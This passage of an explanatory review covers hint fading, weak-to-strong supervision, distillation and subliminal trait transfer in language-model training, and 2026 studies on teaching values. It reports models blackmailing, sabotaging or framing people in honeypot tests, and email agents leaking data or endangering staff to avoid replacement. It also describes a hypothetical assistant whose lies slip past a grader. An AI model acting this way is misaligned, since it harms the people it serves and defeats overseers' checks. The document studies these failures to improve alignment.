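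The gains in mathematics were smaller. One learner scored 70.1%, compared with 68.7% for plain GRPO and 70.0% for SAGE. Another reached 62.4% after 350 steps, compared with 61.1% for a QuestA run of 1,100 steps and the 63.3% that Li and colleagues reported after 2,000 steps. So in mathematics, the teacher model mainly saved training steps and the work of designing a schedule.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also changed or removed parts of the method on ALFWorld.

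| Training | Success without scaffolds |
|---|---|
| Full AutoScaffold | 93.9% |
| Teacher updates every 20 steps instead of 10 | 90.4% |
| Teacher updates every 5 steps | 90.1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 86.7% |
| Strategies in every group | 86.0% |
| Teacher gets a fixed sample of failures, no memory | 85.3% |
| No validation of new strategies | 79.8% |
| Fixed skill bank | 78.6% |

Removing validation lowered performance by 14.1 points, leaving the learner worse than one trained without a teacher. A strategy that the teacher infers from a few failures can be wrong for the rest of the class, and the learner then trains on it for ten steps before the teacher can correct it.

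The fixed skill bank ended 8.1 points below plain reinforcement learning. Its text came from *SKILL0* and was written for other models, so this result doesn't show whether the harm came from keeping the advice fixed, from its poor fit with the learner, or both.

A second experiment isolates the effect of revising the text. At several points between steps 20 and 80, the researchers made three copies of the learner and trained each for 20 more steps, one with the teacher's latest revision, one with the previous text and one with no text. The copy with the revision did best every time.

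The teacher increased its help early in training before reducing it. In one ALFWorld run, it gave more and more help for about 50 steps, cut it almost to zero, and then restored some for tasks with two objects, which were still difficult. In mathematics, it raised the average share of the solution it revealed from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps and then lowered it to 26.7%.

Its instructions suggest withdrawing a strategy once the learner succeeds more than half the time without it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) starts reducing help much earlier. On average, its hints get weaker once the chance of unaided success exceeds $1 - 2^{-1/K}$, where $K$ is the number of unaided attempts per problem. For eight attempts, this threshold is 8%, the success rate at which half of all groups of eight contain at least one success.

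### How a learner comes to depend on a hint

The update makes successful answers more likely when the hint is in the prompt. If an answer was correct only because of what the hint contained, the learner may have learned to use hints and little else. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that has to simplify $x^2 - 5x + 6$. The hint "Try factoring" gives a strategy the learner could have thought of itself, while a hint that the expression equals $(x-2)(x-3)$ does the crucial step for it.

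They measure the difference by comparing how probable the learner finds a correct answer $\tau$ with and without the hint $h$ to the question $q$:

$$\rho = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, h) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q)$$

If $\rho_c$ is the average of this hint reliance over correct answers, and $p_h$ is the success rate with the hint, then the success rate without it is at least

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

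With $p_h = 0.8$ and a reliance of 0.5, the learner would succeed at least 49% of the time without the hint. With a reliance of 4, this guaranteed minimum falls to 1.5%. Xia and colleagues also use reliance to train a second model that writes hints. This model receives a higher reward for hints that produce mixed groups with little reliance. In this training, they divide reliance by the length of the answer, so the score can rank hints but no longer guarantees a minimum success rate.

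The simplest test for dependence on a hint is to remove it and measure success. When Lu and colleagues kept all six skill files in the prompt throughout training, success fell by 12.3 points once they removed the files. When they withdrew the files in stages, success rose by 1.6 points.

Reducing the number of skill files on a schedule was not enough to prevent dependence. When the program kept the same schedule but chose the files at random, success dropped from 76.6% with the files to 62.9% without them. Constant hints do not always create dependence either. QuestA's learners always trained with hints but still improved on tests without them. One likely reason is that a partial solution fits a single problem and leaves the rest of the work to the learner, while a skill file describes a procedure that the learner can look up again in every task.

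The methods differ greatly in how much they let the learner practise alone.

| Method | What changes the amount of help | Practice without help |
|---|---|---|
| QuestA | A fixed switch at step 100 | None |
| SKILL0 | A shrinking limit, and tests of each file | The last of three stages |
| Scaf-GRPO | Failure of all attempts | The first 15% of training, then the first attempts at each problem |
| SAGE | Failure of all attempts | The first attempts at each problem |
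| AutoScaffold | The teacher model's judgement | No strategy in at least half of all groups |

The gap between the learner's success rates with and without help can also guide training. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the gap was small at first because the learner had not yet learned to use the skill files. It then grew, and shrank again as the learner stopped needing them. An overseer could confuse the early and late stages if it looked only at the gap, so it also has to check the success rate without help.

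*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) builds the gap between performance with and without skills into the learner's update. While skills still make a difference, the program adds credit to attempts without them and subtracts it from attempts with them. A 7-billion-parameter learner reached 90.6% on ALFWorld without skills, compared with 85.9% for SKILL0. However, the paper also reports 90.8% for a reinforcement learning method that never used skills, so withdrawing the skills may only have undone the dependence they created.

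Another option is to generate answers with a hint, then remove the hint before training the learner on them. *SIRI* (2026) does this with actions from attempts in which a skill improved the result. Developers use a similar method to teach values, adding instructions when a model generates answers and removing those instructions before training. In mathematics, Liao and colleagues found that a simple version scored 56.5%, compared with 59.2% when the hint stayed in the prompt during the update.

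### Fading when no program can check the answer

In all these experiments, a program or a set of tests could score the learner's work. Zhang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tasks with verifiable solutions and applies less directly to subjective ones. Teaching values this way is harder still, because a wrong verdict can make the learner look ready to work with fewer hints when it isn't.

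Suppose the shop's overseer puts "disclose known defects" in the assistant's prompt and plans to remove this instruction once the assistant succeeds more than half the time without it. The assistant lies in every conversation without the instruction, but the overseer misses 60% of the lies. The overseer therefore measures a 60% success rate and removes the instruction.

Training would also appear to be going well, because at $p = 0.6$, 98% of groups of eight are mixed and so nearly every group produces an update. But these updates favour the lies that the overseer missed over the lies that it caught. The formula for $u(p)$ measures how often the scores differ, regardless of why.

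The overseer can do better in conversations where it already knows the facts. If it sets up a conversation about a kettle that leaks, a simple check can show whether the assistant mentioned the leak. This makes disclosure nearly as easy to check as arithmetic, though it doesn't settle harder questions, such as which defects are serious enough to mention. The test conversations should also cover products that weren't used in training. AutoScaffold's reserved tasks come from the same classes as its training tasks, and if the shop's tests were chosen that way, the overseer would never find out that an assistant is honest about kettles but not about insurance.

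Testing without hints also works for values. The overseer can remove the instruction and count how often the assistant still discloses defects. It could also compute the hint reliance of answers that people have confirmed to be honest. If the assistant assigns these answers about the same probability with and without the instruction, it no longer needs the instruction to give them.

Neither test would expose an assistant that discloses defects only to please its grader, because that motive remains when the instruction is gone. The overseer would also have to vary what the assistant believes about its grader, as in the experiments on o3.

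The shop could also leave the instruction in the prompt permanently, since three words add almost nothing to its length. The assistant would still need practice without the instruction, because a customer might persuade it to ignore those words, or another shop might leave them out. AutoScaffold's limit of half the groups suggests a way to provide this practice without judging when the learner is ready. The overseer would omit the instruction at random from the start of training and score the assistant's honesty both with and without it.

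## When the teacher is wrong, biased or weaker than the learner

An overseer's mistakes upset the timing of hints, and the learner also trains on them. The more closely the learner fits the overseer, the more of its errors it learns, so the right amount of guidance depends on how good the overseer is.

Suppose the shop's overseer decides whether the assistant should disclose a fact in each of 1,000 customer questions, and the assistant trains to make the same decisions. The overseer is right about all 800 questions on products and wrong about all 200 on insurance, so it is right 80% of the time. The assistant starts at 70% accuracy on both topics. It sees more product questions and learns them faster. Halfway through training, it has moved 80% of the way to the overseer's decisions on products but only 20% on insurance.

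| Stage of training | Right on products | Right on insurance | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Halfway | 94% | 56% | 86.4% |
| Perfect fit to the overseer | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Halfway through, the assistant is better than its teacher. Further training makes it agree with the overseer more often and makes its decisions worse.

If the overseer erred at random on a fifth of the questions of each kind, a learner that adopted the overseer's more common decision for each kind would be right every time. More labels help against random errors, but they only reinforce systematic ones. Denser guidance usually brings the learner closer to the overseer with fewer examples, but it can also pass on habits unrelated to the task.

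### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learner can outperform a weak teacher. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people.

They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, errors included. To find the best achievable score, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between the teacher and this ceiling that the student covers:

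$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

In a test with image classifiers, the teacher scored 56.6%, the student trained on its labels scored 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the ceiling, a PGR of about 41.5%.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their teacher's performance and what they could achieve when trained on correct answers. Four of these tasks concerned ethical judgement, but reward modelling, where a model predicts which chatbot answer people prefer, is closer to how developers teach values. On that task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

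The students also overfitted to the weak labels. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. However, finding the peak required correct labels, which a developer with only a weak teacher would not have.

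Burns and colleagues also changed the training loss so that the student could keep its own opinion:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability that a statement is true, $f_w$ is the teacher's, $\hat f$ is the student's own answer converted to 0 or 1, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probability matches the target. If the teacher gives a true statement a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.9, ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.8$. For the weakest teacher and strongest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

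The kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. When Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels. When they added the teacher's label to every prompt, so the student could copy it, the average PGR fell to 0.002. The confidence loss raised it only to 0.046.

These experiments test what a model can judge, not what it will do. The ship dispatchers that chose profit did so even though they knew the charter. A weak overseer might therefore bring out a strong model's knowledge of honesty without making the model act honestly.

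### Learning when to distrust the teacher

Later work has tried to remove the teacher's errors before the student learns them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer was correct from the teacher's internal activity. They then trained the student only on the answers with the highest predicted reliability.

A teacher model with 1 billion parameters answered 43.1% of general knowledge questions correctly, while its 13-billion-parameter student started at 73.8%. Training on a random selection of the teacher's answers raised the student's accuracy to 74.7%. Training on the same number of the teacher's answers that were judged trustworthy raised it to 80.9%. Training on correct answers raised it to 81.2%, so the selected answers from a weak teacher gave almost as much improvement as correct ones.

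The network first has to learn from questions with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that it worked on new sets of questions in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. An overseer's reliability on questions about kettles may likewise be a poor predictor of its reliability on promises to customers.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, the best of four human-tuned methods reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days. Several of their methods corrected weak labels that conflicted with the strong model's own predictions, or gave those labels less weight.

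The agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which a developer without correct labels could not do. The agents' best method also worked in mathematics and coding. But when Wen and colleagues applied another successful method to a production model, the improvement was only 0.5 points, which is within noise. The model's own preferences on that data were too weak to correct the labels, and a student needs some evidence beyond its teacher's labels to discount the teacher's errors.

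Theory also shows why a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses students that learn linearly from several weak teachers. In two cases, the teachers' average squared error was 5, but the student's error was 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student did better when it could not represent the patterns in the teachers' largest errors, and so could not learn them. Even unlimited unlabelled data can't always show which case applies, but a few correct labels can.

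*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger alignment gains when the student was closer in size to its weaker teacher. Weak-to-strong generalization is well established, but no method yet makes it dependable for teaching values.

### When token scores pass on an error

A strong teacher can also mislead a learner. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the learner wrote and that it would not have written itself. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* checked whether the direction of these scores matched the correctness of the learner's answers. For a learner with 1.7 billion parameters, 30.6% of the signals from a 4-billion-parameter teacher conflicted with the correctness of the answer, compared with 50.6% from a 235-billion-parameter teacher. This is a crude test of single tokens, since a failed answer can contain sound steps, but the result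 does not support simply choosing the largest teacher.

How the scores enter the update also matters. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained teachers to end a list of eight items one item early in about 20% of their answers. The learners almost never made this mistake. The paper then compared two kinds of on-policy distillation, both with a signal on every token.

With the usual reverse KL divergence, the error rate rose by less than 0.05 percentage points in 42 training steps. With forward KL, which trains the learner towards the teacher's own choice at each position, it rose by 13 to 23 points. If the learner makes the error with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$, the push towards the error at that decision is proportional to

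$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right] \ \text{(reverse)}, \qquad q-p \ \text{(forward)}$$

With $p = 0.0007$ and $q = 0.2$, these are about 0.004 and 0.2. Reverse KL hardly changes a choice the learner almost never makes. The formulas explain the direction of the result, but they did not accurately predict the speed of learning.

Reverse KL delayed the error but did not prevent it. When training lasted 210 steps, one model learned the error in three of eight runs. Versions of that model that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. Tests that always took the most probable token often missed the inherited error, so Li and colleagues recommend also testing sampled answers. These results all concern mistakes in skill, and the researchers leave open whether rare good behaviour spreads as slowly.

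### Traits in data that seem unrelated

A teacher can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in its answers. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example with a prompt to love cats.
2. The teacher answers requests that have nothing to do with cats.
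3. A student model trains on the requests and answers.
4. The researchers ask the student about animals.

If the student has become fonder of cats, it has learned the trait subliminally. The training data can be just lists of numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used such lists to pass on a favourite colour, but students sometimes picked up a related preference instead.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it did not appear when they came from different ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A prompt to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction even while it writes numbers, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student built from the same model can fit those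 numbers by shifting its own activity in nearly the same direction.

When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the data, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Adding the direction to a model without the prompt was enough to produce the transfer. Since the trait is in the text's statistics, not its meaning, deleting every mention of cats may not help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that filters that judge data by its content may not help.

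### A disposition towards harm in science answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a trait closer to values than a harmless love of cats. They used ordinary training data instead of lists of numbers, which few developers train models on, and students from other base models.

The researchers used 22 short scenarios to train two versions of the model Qwen3-32B. One became more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and the other became less willing. Both versions and the original model then answered questions in science and other technical subjects. They kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained student models on the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

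The students took ManagerBench, a test in which a model running an operation must choose between advancing its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. In a second experiment, the students wrote their own answers to knowledge questions and the teachers only scored the tokens in those answers. The table shows how often students avoided harm.

| Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B, copying answers | Granite-4.1-8B, copying answers | Qwen2.5-7B, token scores | Granite-4.1-8B, token scores |
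|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 28.1% | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Original | 45.6% | 44.7% | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 58.7% | 51.5% | 35.8% | 42.5% |

Among students that copied answers, the choice of teacher shifted results by 27.7 percentage points for Qwen and 23.5 for Granite, compared with a gap of 31.4 points between the two teachers themselves. The students had therefore picked up much of their teacher's disposition about harming people by copying correct answers to science questions. Token scores produced smaller shifts of 7.4 and 9.1 points, but the two experiments used different questions and training methods. Both gave a signal on every token, so how often students got a signal doesn't explain the difference.

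About 2% of the tokens accounted for a large part of the effect. At these tokens, the two teachers would have chosen different words after the same text, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "outcome". Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap to 19.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy on the questions. Leaving out the same number of other tokens didn't reduce the gap consistently.

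Later treatment didn't fully remove the disposition either. When another model rewrote the answers, the students still differed in every combination that Tang and Yen tried. Training students on preferences for safer answers made them avoid harm more often, but the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in 39.3% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the student of the original model.

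The effect was weaker with a teacher from the Mistral family, and Granite students behaved almost the same whichever teacher they had. The teachers' dispositions had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also became more cautious when only property was at risk, so part of the change was a general reluctance to act.

### Sparse scores can carry traits too

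In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the teacher gave the student only one number per attempt. Small student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored each attempt. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, and its score was the log probability it assigned to the text. Each run had a counterpart whose judge preferred a different animal.

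Of 48 combinations of student, judge, text and animals, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's animal, but the effects were small. In a typical case, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the paired runs, and the animal the student named changed in only two combinations. The researchers detected no transfer with judges from another model family.

Replacing the scores with a ranking of the eight attempts made no detectable difference in two combinations. A ranking of eight contains at most $\log_2 8! \approx 15.3$ bits, or about two bits per attempt. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports transfer with only one bit per sample.

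When Kim and Choi used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, six of twelve combinations showed a clear shift in the student at the end of training, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. A sparse signal seems to carry less of the teacher's character than dense imitation does, although no experiment has compared the two with the same trait, models and amount of training.

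### Density for an overseer of uncertain quality

Sparse guidance would have limited the influence of both the harm-accepting teacher and the harm-avoiding one. The science answers contained no rule about protecting people, yet students of the harm-avoiding teacher protected people more often. This is an argument for dense guidance when developers have tested an overseer widely and want the learner to resemble it.

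Sparse feedback also doesn't protect against systematic errors in the score. If the shop's overseer never flatters customers but wrongly gives flattery high marks, a learner that copies the overseer's replies will be honest, but one that learns from its marks may flatter constantly and end up worse than its teacher.

The Pac-Man learners that outperformed weaker advisers could use the game's true score to correct bad advice. An overseer of values usually has no such score, so it needs some cases that people have checked. These checks should cover each kind of case separately, because overall accuracy could be 80% despite a complete failure on insurance.

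If the overseer is wrong in 20% of insurance cases, 50 random checks will almost certainly find at least one error. If it is wrong in 1% of them, 50 checks will miss every error about 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one requires about 300 checks. Where the checks show that the overseer is reliable, it can give dense guidance, and people or a better teacher can handle the other cases. Giving no guidance can be better than giving guidance the developer has no reason to trust. BabyAI learners, for example, did worse with constant advice from small language models than with no advice.

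Checking answers one by one won't reveal a disposition like the one in the science answers, because those answers were all correct. Before using an overseer for dense teaching, developers should test how it behaves when values conflict, including on subjects it won't teach. They should then give the learner the same tests during training, and stop training if the learner increasingly agrees with the overseer while doing worse on cases people have checked.

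## What different kinds and amounts of guidance do to a model's values

Researchers also use conflicts between values to compare ways of teaching. In 2026, several teams trained language models with different kinds of guidance and then put them in situations where behaving well meant giving something up. These experiments test values, or at least behaviour that depends on them, rather than skill. They suggest that the content of guidance matters more than its amount, but few changed only one thing at a time.

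### The same refusal with and without reasons

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that leading models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional test scenarios. In one scenario, a model that handles email reads that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop Anthropic's model Claude from using such information for blackmail.

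Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Fine-tuning the model on examples of the right behaviour in similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (about 30 million tokens) in which the assistant refused the unethical option, and used them for the fine-tuning.

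The researchers then added instructions to the prompt while the model wrote its answers, and removed them before training. The most effective instructions were to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. The model still refused the unethical option in every transcript, but it was more likely to explain why. Training on these answers cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

Two transcripts show the difference. In a plain refusal, an assistant that inspects ships decides not to sabotage a rival system but mostly discusses its tasks and goals. In an answer written under the instructions, an assistant that could alter performance data calls doing so falsification, notes that the measure is unfair, and decides to object through proper channels.

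The plain refusals may have taught so little because they were close to what the model already wrote. They were its own answers, filtered by a judge. If the model already refused 78% of the time in each training scenario, then keeping only the refusals $r$ changes the distribution of its answers by

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x, r)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x)\big) = -\log_2 0.78 \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

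per transcript. The average transcript had about 3,000 tokens, so a signal on every token carried about a third of a bit of news. The instructions changed the text itself, which gave the model more to learn.

The content of the answers made the difference, since density was the same in both cases and results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. It is less clear which part of the content mattered, because the instructions specified what the model should value as well as prompting it to reason. The researchers had also switched off Claude's separate reasoning mode, and the reasoning was part of the visible answer.

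The source of the demonstrations may also have mattered. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had only had supervised fine-tuning and also blackmailed people in this kind of test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the answers removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not. The refusals in Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt came from a model that often misbehaved, so some of its tendency to misbehave may have survived the filter.

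### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A model trained on scenarios that resemble a test can do well on the test and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data that did not resemble the honeypots. In the best set they found, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier outage, suggests separate limits for reversible and risky measures, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

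| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest set of refusals with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score in a separate automated audit for misbehaviour, ahead of the models trained on the 30 million or 85 million tokens.

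Claude produced the advice data in six steps:

1. It divides Anthropic's constitution for Claude into sections that different prompts can cover.
2. It invents situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafts the user's message.
4. It reviews the message and makes it more realistic.
5. It answers the message, with an instruction in its prompt to follow the constitution.
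6. It rereads the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

Leaving out the fourth step raised misbehaviour only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out the sixth step, the revision, raised it to 19%, almost as high as before any training. The unrevised answers also gave advice on users' dilemmas, and Claude wrote them under an instruction to follow the constitution, so the topic and the instruction were not enough to reduce misbehaviour much without the revision.

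This suggests that an overseer should put effort into revising each answer before producing more of them. But the ablation doesn't show what the revision added, which could have been better reasons, more caution or a closer match to the constitution's wording. The comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens also changed the situations and how Claude wrote the answers, so it isn't evidence that less guidance works better.

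### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original misbehaviour. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other parts of training might have caused it and it then spread, or safety training might not have covered the situations where it occurred. They mainly blame the gap in coverage. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, while in the honeypots the model acted as an agent.

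One proposed explanation is that the model falls back on expectations from pretraining when a situation is unfamiliar. A honeypot prompt resembles the opening of a dramatic story, and many stories about AI end with the AI turning on people. A test about sabotaging cancer research supports this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

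The researchers then tried to change these expectations by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but misbehaviour in the honeypots fell significantly. Training on a larger collection, which also included documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Many of the stories described a character's thoughts as well as its actions, including how it set boundaries or handled self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

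The format of the training data also mattered. The researchers rewrote each document about the constitution as a question and answer with the same content, and trained separate models on the two versions. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Documents may have worked better because models acquire most of their facts from documents in pretraining, while an answer in a chat might instead teach them that the assistant makes things up.

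A model could memorise a constitution without adopting it. Among the trained models, those that gave better answers to open-ended questions about values also tended to blackmail less, which suggests some adoption. However, the models with the best results had generally been trained on more documents, which could have improved both scores separately. Models also answered "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" differently, even when their training included good examples. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap.

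Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning to find out whether the effects would last. One version had received only ordinary fine-tuning beforehand. The other three had also been trained on documents about the constitution, and two of these had been trained on carefully written conversations about either avoiding harm or Claude's values. The advantage from the documents and conversations lasted throughout the run.

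This was an easy test, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. It doesn't show that a value would survive training that rewards the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack its reward if the training tasks encourage it.

### Two values from one set of cheese preferences

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether explanations can determine what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. A model spec, much like a constitution, describes how a developer wants its model to behave. In model spec midtraining, the model first trains on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec, then on demonstrations.

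Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. The demonstrations were chats in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, favour American products, or simply like cream cheese.

The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They midtrained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

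The copies generalised differently. The one with the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The one with the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results are averages over four training runs.

The cheese chats were identical, so they could not have caused this difference. In the notation used earlier, $I(V;D) = 0$, because the chats $D$ carried no information about which of the two values $V$ was intended. The documents supplied that information. But the chats still strengthened the intended value, which was weaker in models trained on the documents and then given general training without the chats.

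This is one of the cleanest experiments on values, but also one of the easiest for the model. The model gave up nothing by preferring cheap furniture, and no other training pushed it towards expensive furniture. In the ship-dispatch experiments, documents also determined which of two motives the model adopted when the demonstrations were ambiguous, but a few conflicting demonstrations overrode the documents.

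### How many demonstrations an explanation can replace

Li and colleagues next tested the method in situations where behaving well could leave the model worse off. In these tests, a model working as a company's email agent receives information that it may be replaced. It can then do harm to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment gave reasons not to. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should not trust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each demonstration was a short conversation with one question and one answer, so it looked very different from the tests.

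One comparison used the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, a 2024 method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In this version, the model trained on answers that included such reasoning but did not read the documents first.

| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Answers with reasoning (deliberative alignment) | 48% | 14% |
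| Documents about the spec, then answers | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to these results. Training on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning also did better than training on demonstrations with reasoning. This could matter for oversight, because training a model's written reasoning directly may make that reasoning a less reliable record of how the model decides.

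Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations had no reasoning, and about 10 times fewer if they did. A developer who would otherwise need 40,000 demonstrations could therefore use roughly 700 to 4,000.

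These factors count only demonstrations, but the documents are also guidance, and a developer has to produce 41 million tokens of them. The method mainly replaces examples of behaviour with discussion of the principles behind that behaviour, which may be worthwhile when good examples are hard to produce or check.

The advantage can also disappear with enough data. At the highest data volume, Qwen3-32B almost never misbehaved after training on demonstrations with reasoning, whether or not it had read the documents. The two methods may have become equally good, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference. This part of the study used only one training run per setting, so the exact factors are uncertain.

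### Rules, more rules and explained rules

A developer can write a spec mostly as rules or mostly as reasons. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, and Anthropic's constitution relies more on values and judgement. A model that understands a rule's purpose might work out what to do in a case that no rule covers. But values can be vague, and a longer list of rules covers more cases.

Li and colleagues compared these approaches with three specs that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another also explained the reasons behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many more specific ones and was as long as the spec with explanations. They trained the models on the same number of tokens for each spec.

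Both longer specs reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. To see why, the researchers checked the models' reasoning for policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| More specific rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

In the shop, an assistant given only the rule "disclose known defects" might decide that a leak doesn't count as known because just one customer has reported it. Telling it the reason for the rule, that customers need the facts to choose well, makes this excuse harder to accept. A more specific rule could also settle the case, but only if someone had anticipated it.

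The comparison controls for length, so the advantage of explaining rules over giving more specific ones cannot be due to the extra text alone. However, it measures only one kind of bad reasoning, and for Qwen3-32B the difference was just two percentage points. The results support explaining rules but don't show that a developer can do without specific ones.

### Rules that no demonstration covers

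Baines and colleagues tested whether documents could teach rules that were missing from the demonstrations. Their charter for ship dispatchers had seven clauses. The midtraining documents covered all seven, but the demonstrations used only five.

The models learned the five demonstrated clauses with or without the documents. For the two clauses missing from the demonstrations, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Even with the documents, the better model broke these clauses almost half the time.

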